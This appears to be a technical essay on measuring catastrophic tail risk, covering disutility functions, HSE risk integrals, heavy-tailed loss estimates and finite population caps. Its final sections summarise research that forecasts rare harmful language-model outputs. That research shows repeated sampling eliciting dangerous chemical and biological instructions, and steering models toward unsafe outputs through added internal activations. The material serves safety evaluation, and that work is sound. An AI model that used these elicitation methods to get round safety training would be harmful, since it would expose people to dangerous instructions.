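The last of these matters for a system like service C. Under a simpler rule, with D = 3 for accidents that kill fewer than 10 people and D = 10 for larger ones, halving the accident rate would justify spending up to £300,000 a year for service A and £1 million for service B. Service C's average accident kills 5 people, so a regulator who looked only at the average would set its limit at £300,000. But accidents that kill 10 or more people account for 56% of service C's expected harm. Applying to each accident the factor for its size raises the limit to about £690,000.

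A smoother rule would let D grow as a power of the death toll N. If D = N^0.2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts about 2.5 times as much as a death in a single-fatality accident. The operator's spending limit is then proportional to the reduction in the sum of frequency × N^1.2 over all accidents, which is the same as scoring each accident with the disutility function N^1.2.

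### Disutility functions and HSE's risk integrals

A disutility function turns the size of a loss into a badness score. The simplest version raises the death toll to a power. With a power of 1, the expected score is the expected number of deaths. With a higher power, large accidents get extra weight:

| Power | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
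| 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.63 | Infinite |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10 | Infinite |

In the second row, service B's score is 0.001 × 100^1.2 = 0.25. For service C, the average of N^1.2 is 1.25/(1.25 − 1.2) = 25, and multiplying by the accident rate of 0.02 gives 0.50. As the power approaches service C's tail index of 1.25, the denominator approaches zero. At 1.25 or more, the score is infinite.

The score for service C is suspicious even at a power of 1.2. Nearly a third of it comes from accidents that would kill more than 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. These impossible accidents account for only 0.3% of the service's expected deaths. Anyone using a disutility function on a heavy-tailed loss therefore has to set a maximum loss first.

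HSE used scores of this kind, called risk integrals, to assess chemical sites. Its specialists Hirst and Carter chose a power of 1.4, so an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 631 accidents that each kill one person. HSE's withdrawn guidance puts the upper boundary for the score at about 500,000. We can roughly reproduce this figure by applying a power of 1.4 to a site that follows the British slope-1 line up to 1,000 deaths, with frequencies in millionths per year.

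In these units, service A scores 100,000, a fifth of the limit, and service B scores 631,000, which exceeds it. Service C scores 359,000 and passes if we cap the death toll at 1,000, but it scores 5.5 million, eleven times the limit, if we cap the toll at 8 billion. HSE's tools also calculated expected deaths, the guidance's preferred measure. The three services are equal on that measure.

Expected disutility avoids the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander found in F-N lines. If two systems never have accidents in the same year, their scores add exactly, whatever the sizes of the accidents. But splitting an accident's victims among separately registered services lowers the total score. For example, dividing service B into ten regional services lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.16 at a power of 1.2.

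### Do people care more about large accidents?

HSE tells inspectors that the disproportion factor, D, should reflect the chance of many people dying at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one person each. HSE cites no evidence for this claim about society, and several studies suggest otherwise.

In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes published a study for London Underground, which wanted to know whether to spend more per death averted than road authorities do. They surveyed members of the public to test two possible reasons for spending more, the number of people a single Underground accident can kill and the setting, where passengers have little control over their own safety. They found no good evidence that people wanted to pay more because of the scale of accidents, but the setting justified a value about 50% higher than for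 roads. This would multiply the disproportion factor D by 1.5 for small and large accidents alike.

Rheinberger tested the idea more directly in 2010. In two experiments, he asked members of the public and hazard experts to evaluate risks involving between 1 and 100 deaths. Neither group gave large accidents the extra weight that many official guidelines assume.

The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In a study published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about a disease that was expected to kill 600. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people were given the same choice in terms of deaths, and 78% preferred a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 deaths for certain. A regulator would conclude from the first survey that the public is averse to large losses of life,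 and from the second the opposite. Answers like these are a poor basis for setting a power of 1.2 or 1.4.

### Accidents as signals

A large accident can do harm beyond the deaths it causes, for instance by destroying trust in a technology. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor guide to this wider harm. A train crash that kills many people may do little to change how the public views trains, because people already understand the danger. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause far more disruption if people take it as a sign that worse is coming.

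We can quantify such a signal. The earlier version of service B had a 1% chance of a flaw that causes an accident in one year out of ten. Before any accident, expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. An accident proves that the flaw exists, which raises expected harm to 10 deaths a year until someone fixes it. If the first accident happened to kill one person instead of 100, it would be just as informative.

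A disutility function based on the death toll would miss this, so it is better to model the consequences directly, including the cost of shutting the service down, the benefits its users would lose, and the damage if other companies have the same flaw. The model should also count any benefit from an accident revealing a fault early. For familiar technologies, most of these effects may be small, in which case there is little reason to weight deaths by the size of the accident.

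HSE treats the loss of public trust as a separate harm. This is reasonable if people would, for example, refuse a useful medical service after an accident. But a regulator who adds that harm and also uses a high power to weight large accidents would count some of it twice.

### Equal risks and large accidents

Giving large accidents extra weight can also make everyone less safe. Suppose service B has 100 users and its accident kills all of them, so each user has a 0.001 chance of dying per year. A rival service also has 100 users, each with an independent 0.002 chance of dying per year. Its accidents rarely kill more than one person in a year. If each year's deaths are raised to the power 1.2, the rival's expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for service B. A regulator using this score would prefer the rival, even though its users are twice as likely to die.

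The regulator would probably struggle to justify this choice to the users, who could reasonably object that each of them cares about staying alive and gains nothing from dying on a different day from the others. Economists call this choice a violation of the ex ante Pareto principle, which holds that an option is better if it gives every person better prospects. To defend the regulator, we would need to find a harm to someone else, such as families who lose several members at once or a town that loses its only doctors. Those harms may well be real, but they should be included in the loss estimate.

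Keeney found a different conflict in 1980, between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk equally. Suppose one plan would certainly kill one of two people and leave the other safe, while a second plan would give each person an independent 50% chance of dying. The second plan shares the risk equally, but it has a one-in-four chance of killing both people.

If one death has a badness of 1 and two deaths together have a badness of x, the first plan scores 1 and the alternative scores 0.5 + x/4. The alternative is fairer, but it has the better (lower) score only if x is less than 2. Someone averse to catastrophes thinks two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one, so for them x is greater than 2. Keeney showed that the same conflict arises for larger groups.

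Keeney's result depends on the two risks being independent. If two people toss a coin for who dies, they share the risk equally and only one dies, which satisfies both concerns. The conflict is also tiny at the levels of risk that regulators usually consider. If two people each have an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the chance that both die is one in ten billion. A regulator who gave even a little separate weight to fairness would still choose to share the risk. Keeney's proof is a good reason not to expect one function of the death toll to capture every moral concern, but a weak practical objection to giving large accidents extra weight.

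### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers another defence of extra caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person may care about how outcomes are spread across the possibilities, as well as about their average. Ordinary expected utility theory allows aversion to large accidents only if the hundredth death is worse than the first. On Buchak's view, a person can give more weight to the worst possibilities even if every death is equally bad.

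Her rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p) that depends on the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives improvements less weight, for example with r(p) = p².

Service B's worst outcome is −100, and there is a 0.999 probability of improving on it by 100, so its value is −100 + 0.999² × 100, or about −0.2. Service A's value is −1 + 0.9² × 1 = −0.19, and service C's is about −0.2. All three values are roughly twice as bad as the expected harm of 0.1, and they differ little from one another. Squaring the probability can at most double the weight of a rare disaster, however many people it kills.

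Only a function that rises steeply when p is close to 1 would produce a much stronger preference for service A. CVaR is an extreme case, because it ignores everything outside the tail. When deaths are the unit of utility, Buchak's rule with a cautious r is a spectral risk measure, which weights losses by rank. Her theory explains why a rational person might use such a measure, but lets that person choose how cautious to be. A regulator acting for millions of people would still need to say whose attitude to risk it was using.

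Critics also ask which set of possibilities the rule should cover. Thoma and Weisberg argued in 2017 that Buchak's theory applies to a person's prospects as a whole, and that it may then fail to explain the cautious choices it was meant to justify. A regulator who applied the rule to a country's yearly death toll from all accidents would face a similar problem. If that toll already varies by several hundred, 100 extra deaths from service B would hardly affect which years are the worst, so the rule would treat services A and B almost alike. Only much larger accidents, such as service C's worst, would get noticeably more weight.

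### The loss of a community or of humanity

Some disasters destroy things that would survive the same number of separate deaths. If an accident kills all 500 people in a village, it may also end a dialect, local institutions and the network of neighbours who would normally help the bereaved. Five hundred deaths spread across a city of five million would do none of this. In such cases the harm grows faster than the death toll, so one can think the village's loss is worse without having any special aversion to risk.

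Raising the death toll to a power is a crude way to represent this, because it gives both accidents the same score. The harm to the community depends on the share of its people who die and whether enough survive to rebuild it. An analyst could instead list the loss of the community as a separate harm, with its own probability and value. People would find it very hard to agree on that value, but they could at least see what they disagreed about.

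The largest case is human extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing.

Parfit's view is incompatible with the usual disutility functions. With a power of 1.2, killing everyone scores only 1.2% more than killing 99% of people, and with a power of 2 the difference is 2%. Someone who agrees with Parfit should instead count lost future lives as part of the loss. For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. Counting a trillion people who would otherwise have lived raises the expected loss to about a million lives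 a year, so the ordinary mean gives extinction enormous weight without any adjustment for catastrophe.

The result depends almost entirely on the trillion, a number that no accident record could support. It also depends on whether preventing someone's birth is a harm at all, which philosophers dispute. Risk aversion doesn't settle this and can reverse the usual conclusion. Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that, under Buchak's rule, a sufficiently cautious person who cares about the far future might prefer to hasten extinction, because the worst possible outcome could be a very long future full of suffering.

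## What heavy tails do to each measure

Service C has a tail index α of 1.25, which makes some disutility scores infinite but leaves expected harm finite. If α were slightly lower, expected harm and CVaR would be much larger.

### Why CVaR is a multiple of VaR

Suppose that beyond VaR the chance of a loss above x is proportional to 1/x^α. Among the years with a loss above VaR, the share with a loss above x is then (VaR/x)^α. The area under that curve is the average amount by which these losses exceed VaR, so

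CVaR = VaR + ∫ (VaR/x)^α dx, with x running from VaR to infinity

If α is above 1, the integral equals VaR/(α − 1), which gives

CVaR = VaR × α/(α − 1)

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) uses the same formula to estimate how many people an ongoing epidemic will eventually kill. With an α of 1.25, an epidemic that had already killed a million people would, on average, kill 5 million in total.

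If α is 1 or below, the area under the curve is infinite, and so is CVaR. The table keeps service C's 0.02 yearly chance of an accident and changes only α:

| Tail index α | Expected harm (deaths a year) | VaR at 99.9% | CVaR at 99.9% | CVaR at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 7.4 | 22 | 103 |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 11 | 55 | 347 |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 15 | 168 | 1,359 |
| 1 | Infinite | 20 | Infinite | Infinite |

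When α falls from 1.5 to 1.1, VaR at 99.9% only doubles, but CVaR rises almost eightfold. At 99.99%, CVaR rises thirteenfold. A grader who moves to a higher confidence level to focus on disasters therefore gets a score that depends even more on α.

Accidents that kill more than u people make up a share u^−α of service C's accidents, and their average toll is u times the overall average, so they account for a share u^(1−α) of expected harm. At an α of 1.25, accidents with more than 100 deaths account for 32% of the harm. Those with more than 10,000 deaths account for 10%, although service C would have one that large only about once in five million years. At an α of 1.1, the shares are 63% and 40%.

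### When the score is infinite

CVaR can't rescue a grade when expected harm is infinite. The mean is made up of two parts:

mean = p × (average of the milder outcomes) + (1 − p) × CVaR

If the mean is infinite, CVaR is infinite at every level below 100%. The milder outcomes that CVaR leaves out are no worse than VaR, so their average is finite and the average of the rest must be infinite. Other spectral measures have the same problem because their weights never fall as outcomes get worse.

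A system with an infinite score can't improve it by having fewer accidents. If service C had an α of 0.8, halving its accident rate would make every death toll half as likely, which is clearly safer, but its expected harm and CVaR would still be infinite.

The disproportion test also breaks down when expected harm is infinite. A measure that halves that harm has an infinite benefit, so the operator could never refuse it, whatever its cost or the value of D. Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009, Martin Weitzman described in his "dismal theorem" conditions under which extreme risks make ordinary cost-benefit analysis fail, and William Nordhaus published a critique the same year.

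### Wars, epidemics and other disasters

Published estimates of α are often below 1. Chen and Wang (2024) survey many of them in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* and describe two common methods. The Hill estimator divides each loss above a threshold by the threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and estimates α as one divided by that average. The other method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is 1/α when the tail is heavy.

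The main estimates come from *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) for wars and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) for epidemics.

| Losses | Data and method | Estimated α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, 1823–2003; maximum likelihood | 0.53 | Clauset |
| Epidemics | About 25 with more than 200,000 deaths, since 429 BC; generalized Pareto | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
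| Epidemics | 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths, from the same list; maximum likelihood | 0.34 | Corral |
| Cyber losses | Two earlier studies | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear accidents | One earlier study | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Earthquakes | Seismic theory | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational losses | Eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | Largest 5% or so of costs; Hill estimator | 0.85 | Chen and Wang |

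(Clauset reports an exponent of 1.53 because he describes the probability of each exact size, not the probability of exceeding it. We have to subtract 1 to get α.)

According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median war between states caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. Clauset finds that a power law fits the larger wars well.

It is harder to say whether an estimate from past wars still applies. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, and some researchers think the world has become more peaceful. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful. He estimates that the current pattern would have to last another century or so to be convincing evidence of a change. The risk may still have fallen modestly since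 1945, but a few quiet decades are weak evidence of a change in a heavy-tailed risk.

The epidemic estimates are less certain. Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The mean is finite if ξ is below 1, and their estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above that. Corral reanalysed their data and found that α rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds. A true power law would give roughly the same α at each threshold. He also simulated deaths from a log-normal distribution, whose mean is finite, and couldn't distinguish the results from the real record. The Hill estimator can't show whether the tail follows a power law, because it assumes one and returns a positive α either way.

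The list of epidemics is also incomplete. Its only entry between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death, and Corral points out that the list omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

These disagreements matter a lot for the average. The 18 recorded epidemics that killed at least a million people have an average toll of about 21 million. Corral's log-normal curve gives an average of 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives an infinite one. Despite his criticism, Corral regards even the log-normal risk as enormous.

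There are theoretical reasons to expect very heavy tails when harm spreads. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that deaths can have an infinite mean even if the growth rate of an epidemic is thin-tailed. For example, if an outbreak multiplies the number of deaths by e^R, where R is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2, the chance that the multiplier exceeds x is x^−0.5, so α is 0.5. Corral gets the same value from a simple model in which each infected person infects one other on average, and he thinks efforts to contain an epidemic could push it towards that rate of infection.

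For banks, six of the eight business lines have an estimated α below 1, but only two are significantly below it. The cyber estimates have a different weakness. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) notes that there are far too few cyber catastrophes to test whether their losses follow a power law, so it assumes that they follow the same distribution as smaller incidents and extrapolates to losses of $100 billion and more. That assumption could easily be wrong, since a catastrophe that hits thousands of companies through one shared flaw may have little in common with an ordinary data breach.

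### What is known about AI losses

There is some evidence about how severe AI errors are, but not about the tail of the losses they cause. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) scored the severity of errors made by 21 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. A stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than a power law, fitted the scores best for 13 models. An ordinary exponential fitted best for four models and a power law with a cut-off for the other four. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model.

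AI losses could still have a heavy tail. The severity scale has only eight levels above zero, so it can't measure how often losses of different sizes occur beyond the top level. Severity scores also aren't losses, because the damage from a wrong answer depends on who acts on it. A wrong drug dose could harm one patient, or thousands if a hospital chain copies it into its software.

Insurers have some information about actual losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest loss from a single incident seems to be rising. Its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to the growing number of wrongful death lawsuits in 2026. This is a reason to worry about the tail, but a few court cases aren't enough to estimate α.

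Other work starts from theory or judgement. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows mathematically how random fluctuations near a critical threshold could produce sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour and heavy-tailed damage. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) takes a distribution for conventional warehouse robots and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts can choose initial values for ε and the shape parameter ξ, which can be adjusted once there is enough data.

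If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite however small ε is. At a ξ of 0.9, an extreme failure has a finite average size, and a small ε keeps its contribution to the mean small. An expert who cannot decide between 0.9 and 1.1 therefore cannot say whether the mean is finite.

None of these works estimates a tail index from harm that AI systems have caused. We don't know whether α is above or below 1, or whether a power law is the right shape. Srivastava's sensible approach is to use tail measures only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and otherwise to report stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share.

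### When sharing a risk makes it worse

Insurers normally reduce risk by sharing it. If two insurers face independent losses, each can take half of both, which usually makes very bad years rarer. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that sharing has the opposite effect when independent losses follow the same power law with an infinite mean. Every way of splitting the exposure then raises the chance of exceeding any threshold above the minimum loss.

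For example, suppose losses are independent, each is at least $1 million, and the chance that a loss exceeds $x million is 1/x, so α is 1. An insurer that covers one whole loss has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. An insurer that covers half of each of two losses will lose more than $10 million whenever either loss exceeds $19 million, because the other is at least $1 million. The chance of that is 1 − (18/19)² = 10.25%. Adding the cases where neither loss exceeds $19 million but the two total more than $20 million raises the chance to 11.5%. The second insurer is also more likely than the first to exceed any other threshold above $1 million.

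Sharing makes each insurer's losses smaller but more frequent, and the extra frequency matters more when the tail index α is below 1. At very high thresholds, splitting the exposure equally among n independent losses multiplies the chance of exceeding the threshold by about n^(1−α), because any of the n losses could cause it but each has to be n times as large. With 100 losses, the chance rises tenfold if α is 0.5 and falls by about two thirds if α is 1.25. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (Yuen, Stoev and Cooley, 2020) describes the same reversal at extreme levels of VaR, where independent losses give the lowest VaR when the mean is finite but not when it is infinite.

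The theorem can't apply to service C, whose mean is finite. Sharing leaves the mean unchanged, so the exceedance curve can't rise at every threshold. But sharing still helps much less than an insurer used to thin-tailed losses would expect.

Later work covers more realistic cases. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, show that each step towards an even split increases the risk, including for losses that only follow a rare triggering event. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, finds that for whole-number losses, such as deaths, the reversal can fail for some uneven splits but still holds for equal ones.

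The theorem doesn't justify having everyone use the same AI model, because it assumes that a model with a tenth of the exposure causes a tenth of the loss. That may be true of mistaken refunds, but if a model helps someone release a pathogen, the release could kill just as many people even if the model has a tenth of the users. The argument for relying on one model also fails if α is well above 1, and nobody knows whether it is.

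### Does a finite population solve the problem?

An accident can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use this limit to rule out an infinite mean for war deaths, although their data on 565 conflicts look as if the mean were infinite. This might suggest that infinite means have no bearing on real risks.

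The population does make the mean finite, but the result may then depend mostly on the cap. The table keeps service C's accident rate and counts any toll above the cap as equal to it:

| Maximum deaths | Expected harm, α = 1.25 | Expected harm, α = 1 | Expected harm, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 1 million | 0.097 | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| 8 billion | 0.10 | 0.48 | 457 |
| No maximum | 0.10 | Infinite | Infinite |

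When α is 1.25, the cap on deaths per accident has little effect on expected harm. When α is 0.6, which is within the range of estimates for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, raising the cap from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion multiplies expected harm by 600, to 457 deaths a year. About 97% of that total comes from deaths beyond the first million in an accident, and an accident that kills more than a million people would happen about once in 200,000 years.

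CVaR gives little information beyond the mean when the tail is this heavy. With a cap of 8 billion deaths and an α of 0.6, CVaR at 99.9% is about 457,000 deaths, which is roughly 1,000 times the mean because almost all the harm falls in the worst 0.1% of years.

Expected harm also depends on how the analyst treats losses near the cap. Discarding tolls above 8 billion, instead of counting them as 8 billion, lowers it from 457 deaths a year to 274. Corral likewise objects to adding a sharp cut-off to the epidemic data, because the result depends on where the cut-off is and how quickly the curve falls towards it.

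Cirillo and Taleb handle the cap more carefully in their study of epidemics. They rescale death tolls so that the cap, the world population of 7.7 billion, becomes infinite, while tolls far below it barely change. They then fit a power law to the rescaled data and convert the result back. This gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. Halving the maximum in their formula lowers the average to about 15 million, so the cap matters here too, though much less than in the table.

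The size of the population sets a maximum for deaths. Financial losses have no such obvious maximum, and a developer who chose the cap would have good reason to choose a low one. An insurance policy caps only what the insurer pays, and the rest of the loss falls on the victims. A regulator who used the policy limit as the cap would therefore ignore the losses that insurance doesn't cover.

A cap on losses doesn't always stop sharing from raising VaR either. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, prove that the increase persists at thresholds well below the cap. In the earlier example with an α of 1, capping each loss at $1 billion has no effect at thresholds up to $500 million, so sharing still raises VaR at 99% from $100 million to about $103 million. With the cap, CVaR is finite, and because it is subadditive, sharing can't raise it. The two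 measures can therefore rank sharing and not sharing in opposite orders for the same losses.

### Quantiles and limits at fixed sizes

A quantile and the chance of exceeding a fixed death toll are both finite however heavy the tail is, so both can be calculated without capping the death toll. If service C had an α of 0.6, its VaR at 99.9% would be 147 deaths and its yearly chance of killing more than a million people would be about one in 200,000. When the mean may be infinite, Chen and Wang recommend statistical methods based on ranking losses over methods based on averaging them.

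The grader still has to choose the level or the death tolls, and losses beyond the largest one chosen don't affect the score. A regulator could add a check at a million deaths, but the probability at that size would depend almost entirely on the assumed α. Changing α from 1.25 to 0.6 makes an accident with more than 100 deaths 20 times as likely, and one with more than a million deaths about 8,000 times as likely.

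### Disutility with an upper limit

The grader could also make the badness score level off at a maximum. A score that grows slowly but without limit can still have an infinite expected value, as variants of the St. Petersburg paradox show. In the original paradox, a lottery pays 2^n dollars with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its expected payoff is infinite. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, which makes the lottery's expected value finite. But Chen and Wang point out that it is easy to design another lottery whose payoff has an infinite expected logarithm. Only a score with a maximum has a finite expected value for every possible distribution.

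One such score is N × K/(N + K), where N is the number of deaths and K is the score's upper limit. It is close to N for small accidents. Counting every toll above K as K would also work. The arithmetic would then be the same as for a capped loss, but the justification would differ. A limit on disutility is a judgement that deaths beyond some point hardly make an accident worse, whereas a cap on losses is a claim about what can happen, which evidence could refute.

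For a company, that judgement can reflect its finances. Chen and colleagues give limited liability as an example, since a company that can't lose more than it owns has no financial reason to care how far a loss exceeds its assets. A developer with $10 billion in assets would treat a $20 billion accident and a $2 trillion accident alike. A regulator acting for the public can't rely on that reasoning and would have to defend its own value of K.

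That would be difficult, because a bounded score makes the regulator willing to risk the worst disasters to avoid smaller, certain ones. With a K of 1,000, an accident that is certain to kill 10,000 people scores 909. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people scores only 100, so the regulator would choose the 10% chance of extinction. Raising K to a million would reverse that choice, but the regulator would still prefer a 10% chance of extinction to the certain death of a million people.

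## Measuring the tail of an AI system's harm

Every measure described so far requires probabilities for accidents that may never have happened. A developer can collect some evidence by testing the system repeatedly. If n independent trials all end without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system with failure rate f has a (1 − f)^n chance of passing all n trials, which is 5% when f is about 3/n.

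The British limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 5,000 per trial takes about 15,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the test needs about 24,000 trials. A perfect score on a benchmark with 1,000 prompts shows only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 333.

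The limit is per year, so each trial has to be a year of operation. A developer could run 1,000 copies of a model for 15 years, but the copies share the model's flaws, so they aren't independent trials. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't make the task easier. For a service with a million conversations a year, a yearly limit of 1 in 5,000 allows one fatal conversation in 5 billion, and supporting that rate would take 15 billion conversations without a death.

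### Errors in an estimated CVaR

More data also makes an estimate of CVaR more accurate, but slowly. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a formula that leads to this standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

standard error = SD(max(L, VaR)) / ((1 − p) × √n)

SD is the standard deviation and n is the number of observed losses. As the tail gets narrower, the numerator shrinks, but 1 − p shrinks faster, so the standard error grows. For 10,000 losses drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the standard error is 0.06 at the 95% level, 0.14 at 99% and 0.45 at 99.9%.

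Heavy tails make CVaR much harder to estimate. If the tail index α is above 2, the variance is finite, and halving the error takes four times as much data. If α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks only as n^−(1 − 1/α). Halving it then takes 8 times as much data at an α of 1.5, and 32 times as much at service C's 1.25. If α is 1 or below, CVaR is infinite. Most samples contain none of the largest accidents and give estimates that are too low, while a few give estimates that are far too high.

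Peaks-over-threshold fitting gets more out of the same record. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution above a moderately high threshold u, as in the epidemic studies, and uses the fitted curve to calculate the chance of larger losses:

P(L > x) = P(L > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ is the shape parameter and σ is the scale parameter. If ξ is below 1, CVaR is (VaR + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

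Records of service C covering 10,000 years would contain about 200 accidents. Without a fitted curve, the estimate of CVaR at 99.99% is the death toll in the worst year, typically about 93, which is far below the true CVaR of 347. An analyst who fits a power law to all 200 accidents would estimate α with a standard error of about 0.09. One standard error either way gives a CVaR between about 210 and 690, which is a wide range but roughly centred on the true value.

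The method assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the largest recorded loss. That assumption can be doubtful, as we saw with epidemics, where Corral's estimates of α rose with the threshold. The method also needs some losses above the threshold, so a developer whose trials produced no losses has no data to fit.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

AI developers have an advantage over insurers because they can run a model on the same prompt as often as they like. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then answer it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a prompt produces a specified behaviour its elicitation probability. Developers can use it to measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure, even if no test produced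 one.

They use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a much larger deployment:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to the score −log(−log(probability)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
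4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. The line is straight for one of these, the Gumbel type.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks it by another third, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

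Many prompts that each rarely produce a harmful behaviour can together be as dangerous as one prompt that often produces it. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast both this combined risk and the risk from the worst single prompt.

The main experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but they were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some misses must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts, was off by a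 factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

To save computing power, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the true probability of a harmful answer is higher. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete answers per prompt and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

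The method has two main weaknesses. It relies on only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can change the line's slope a lot. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. An attacker who studies the model and adapts breaks that assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't test that case. They checked deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. They think the line would extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it that far.

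### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will include no harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. They make a less safe version of the model, sample from it, and then correct for the difference between the two versions.

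The correction weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose only one answer is harmful, with a probability of 0.0001 under the real model and 0.5 under the unsafe one. Each appearance then gets a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, the answer appears about 250 times, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches its probability under the real model.

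The researchers make the unsafe version by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference as the model runs. If they add too much, the unsafe version gives answers the real model would almost never give, and the estimate becomes erratic. They therefore mix the two models, or let the unsafe one write the first few words and the real one finish. An automatic search chooses the settings using 10% of the prompts.

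They tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any of the tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. Brute-force sampling alone gave a striking result:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its likeliest next word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
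| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
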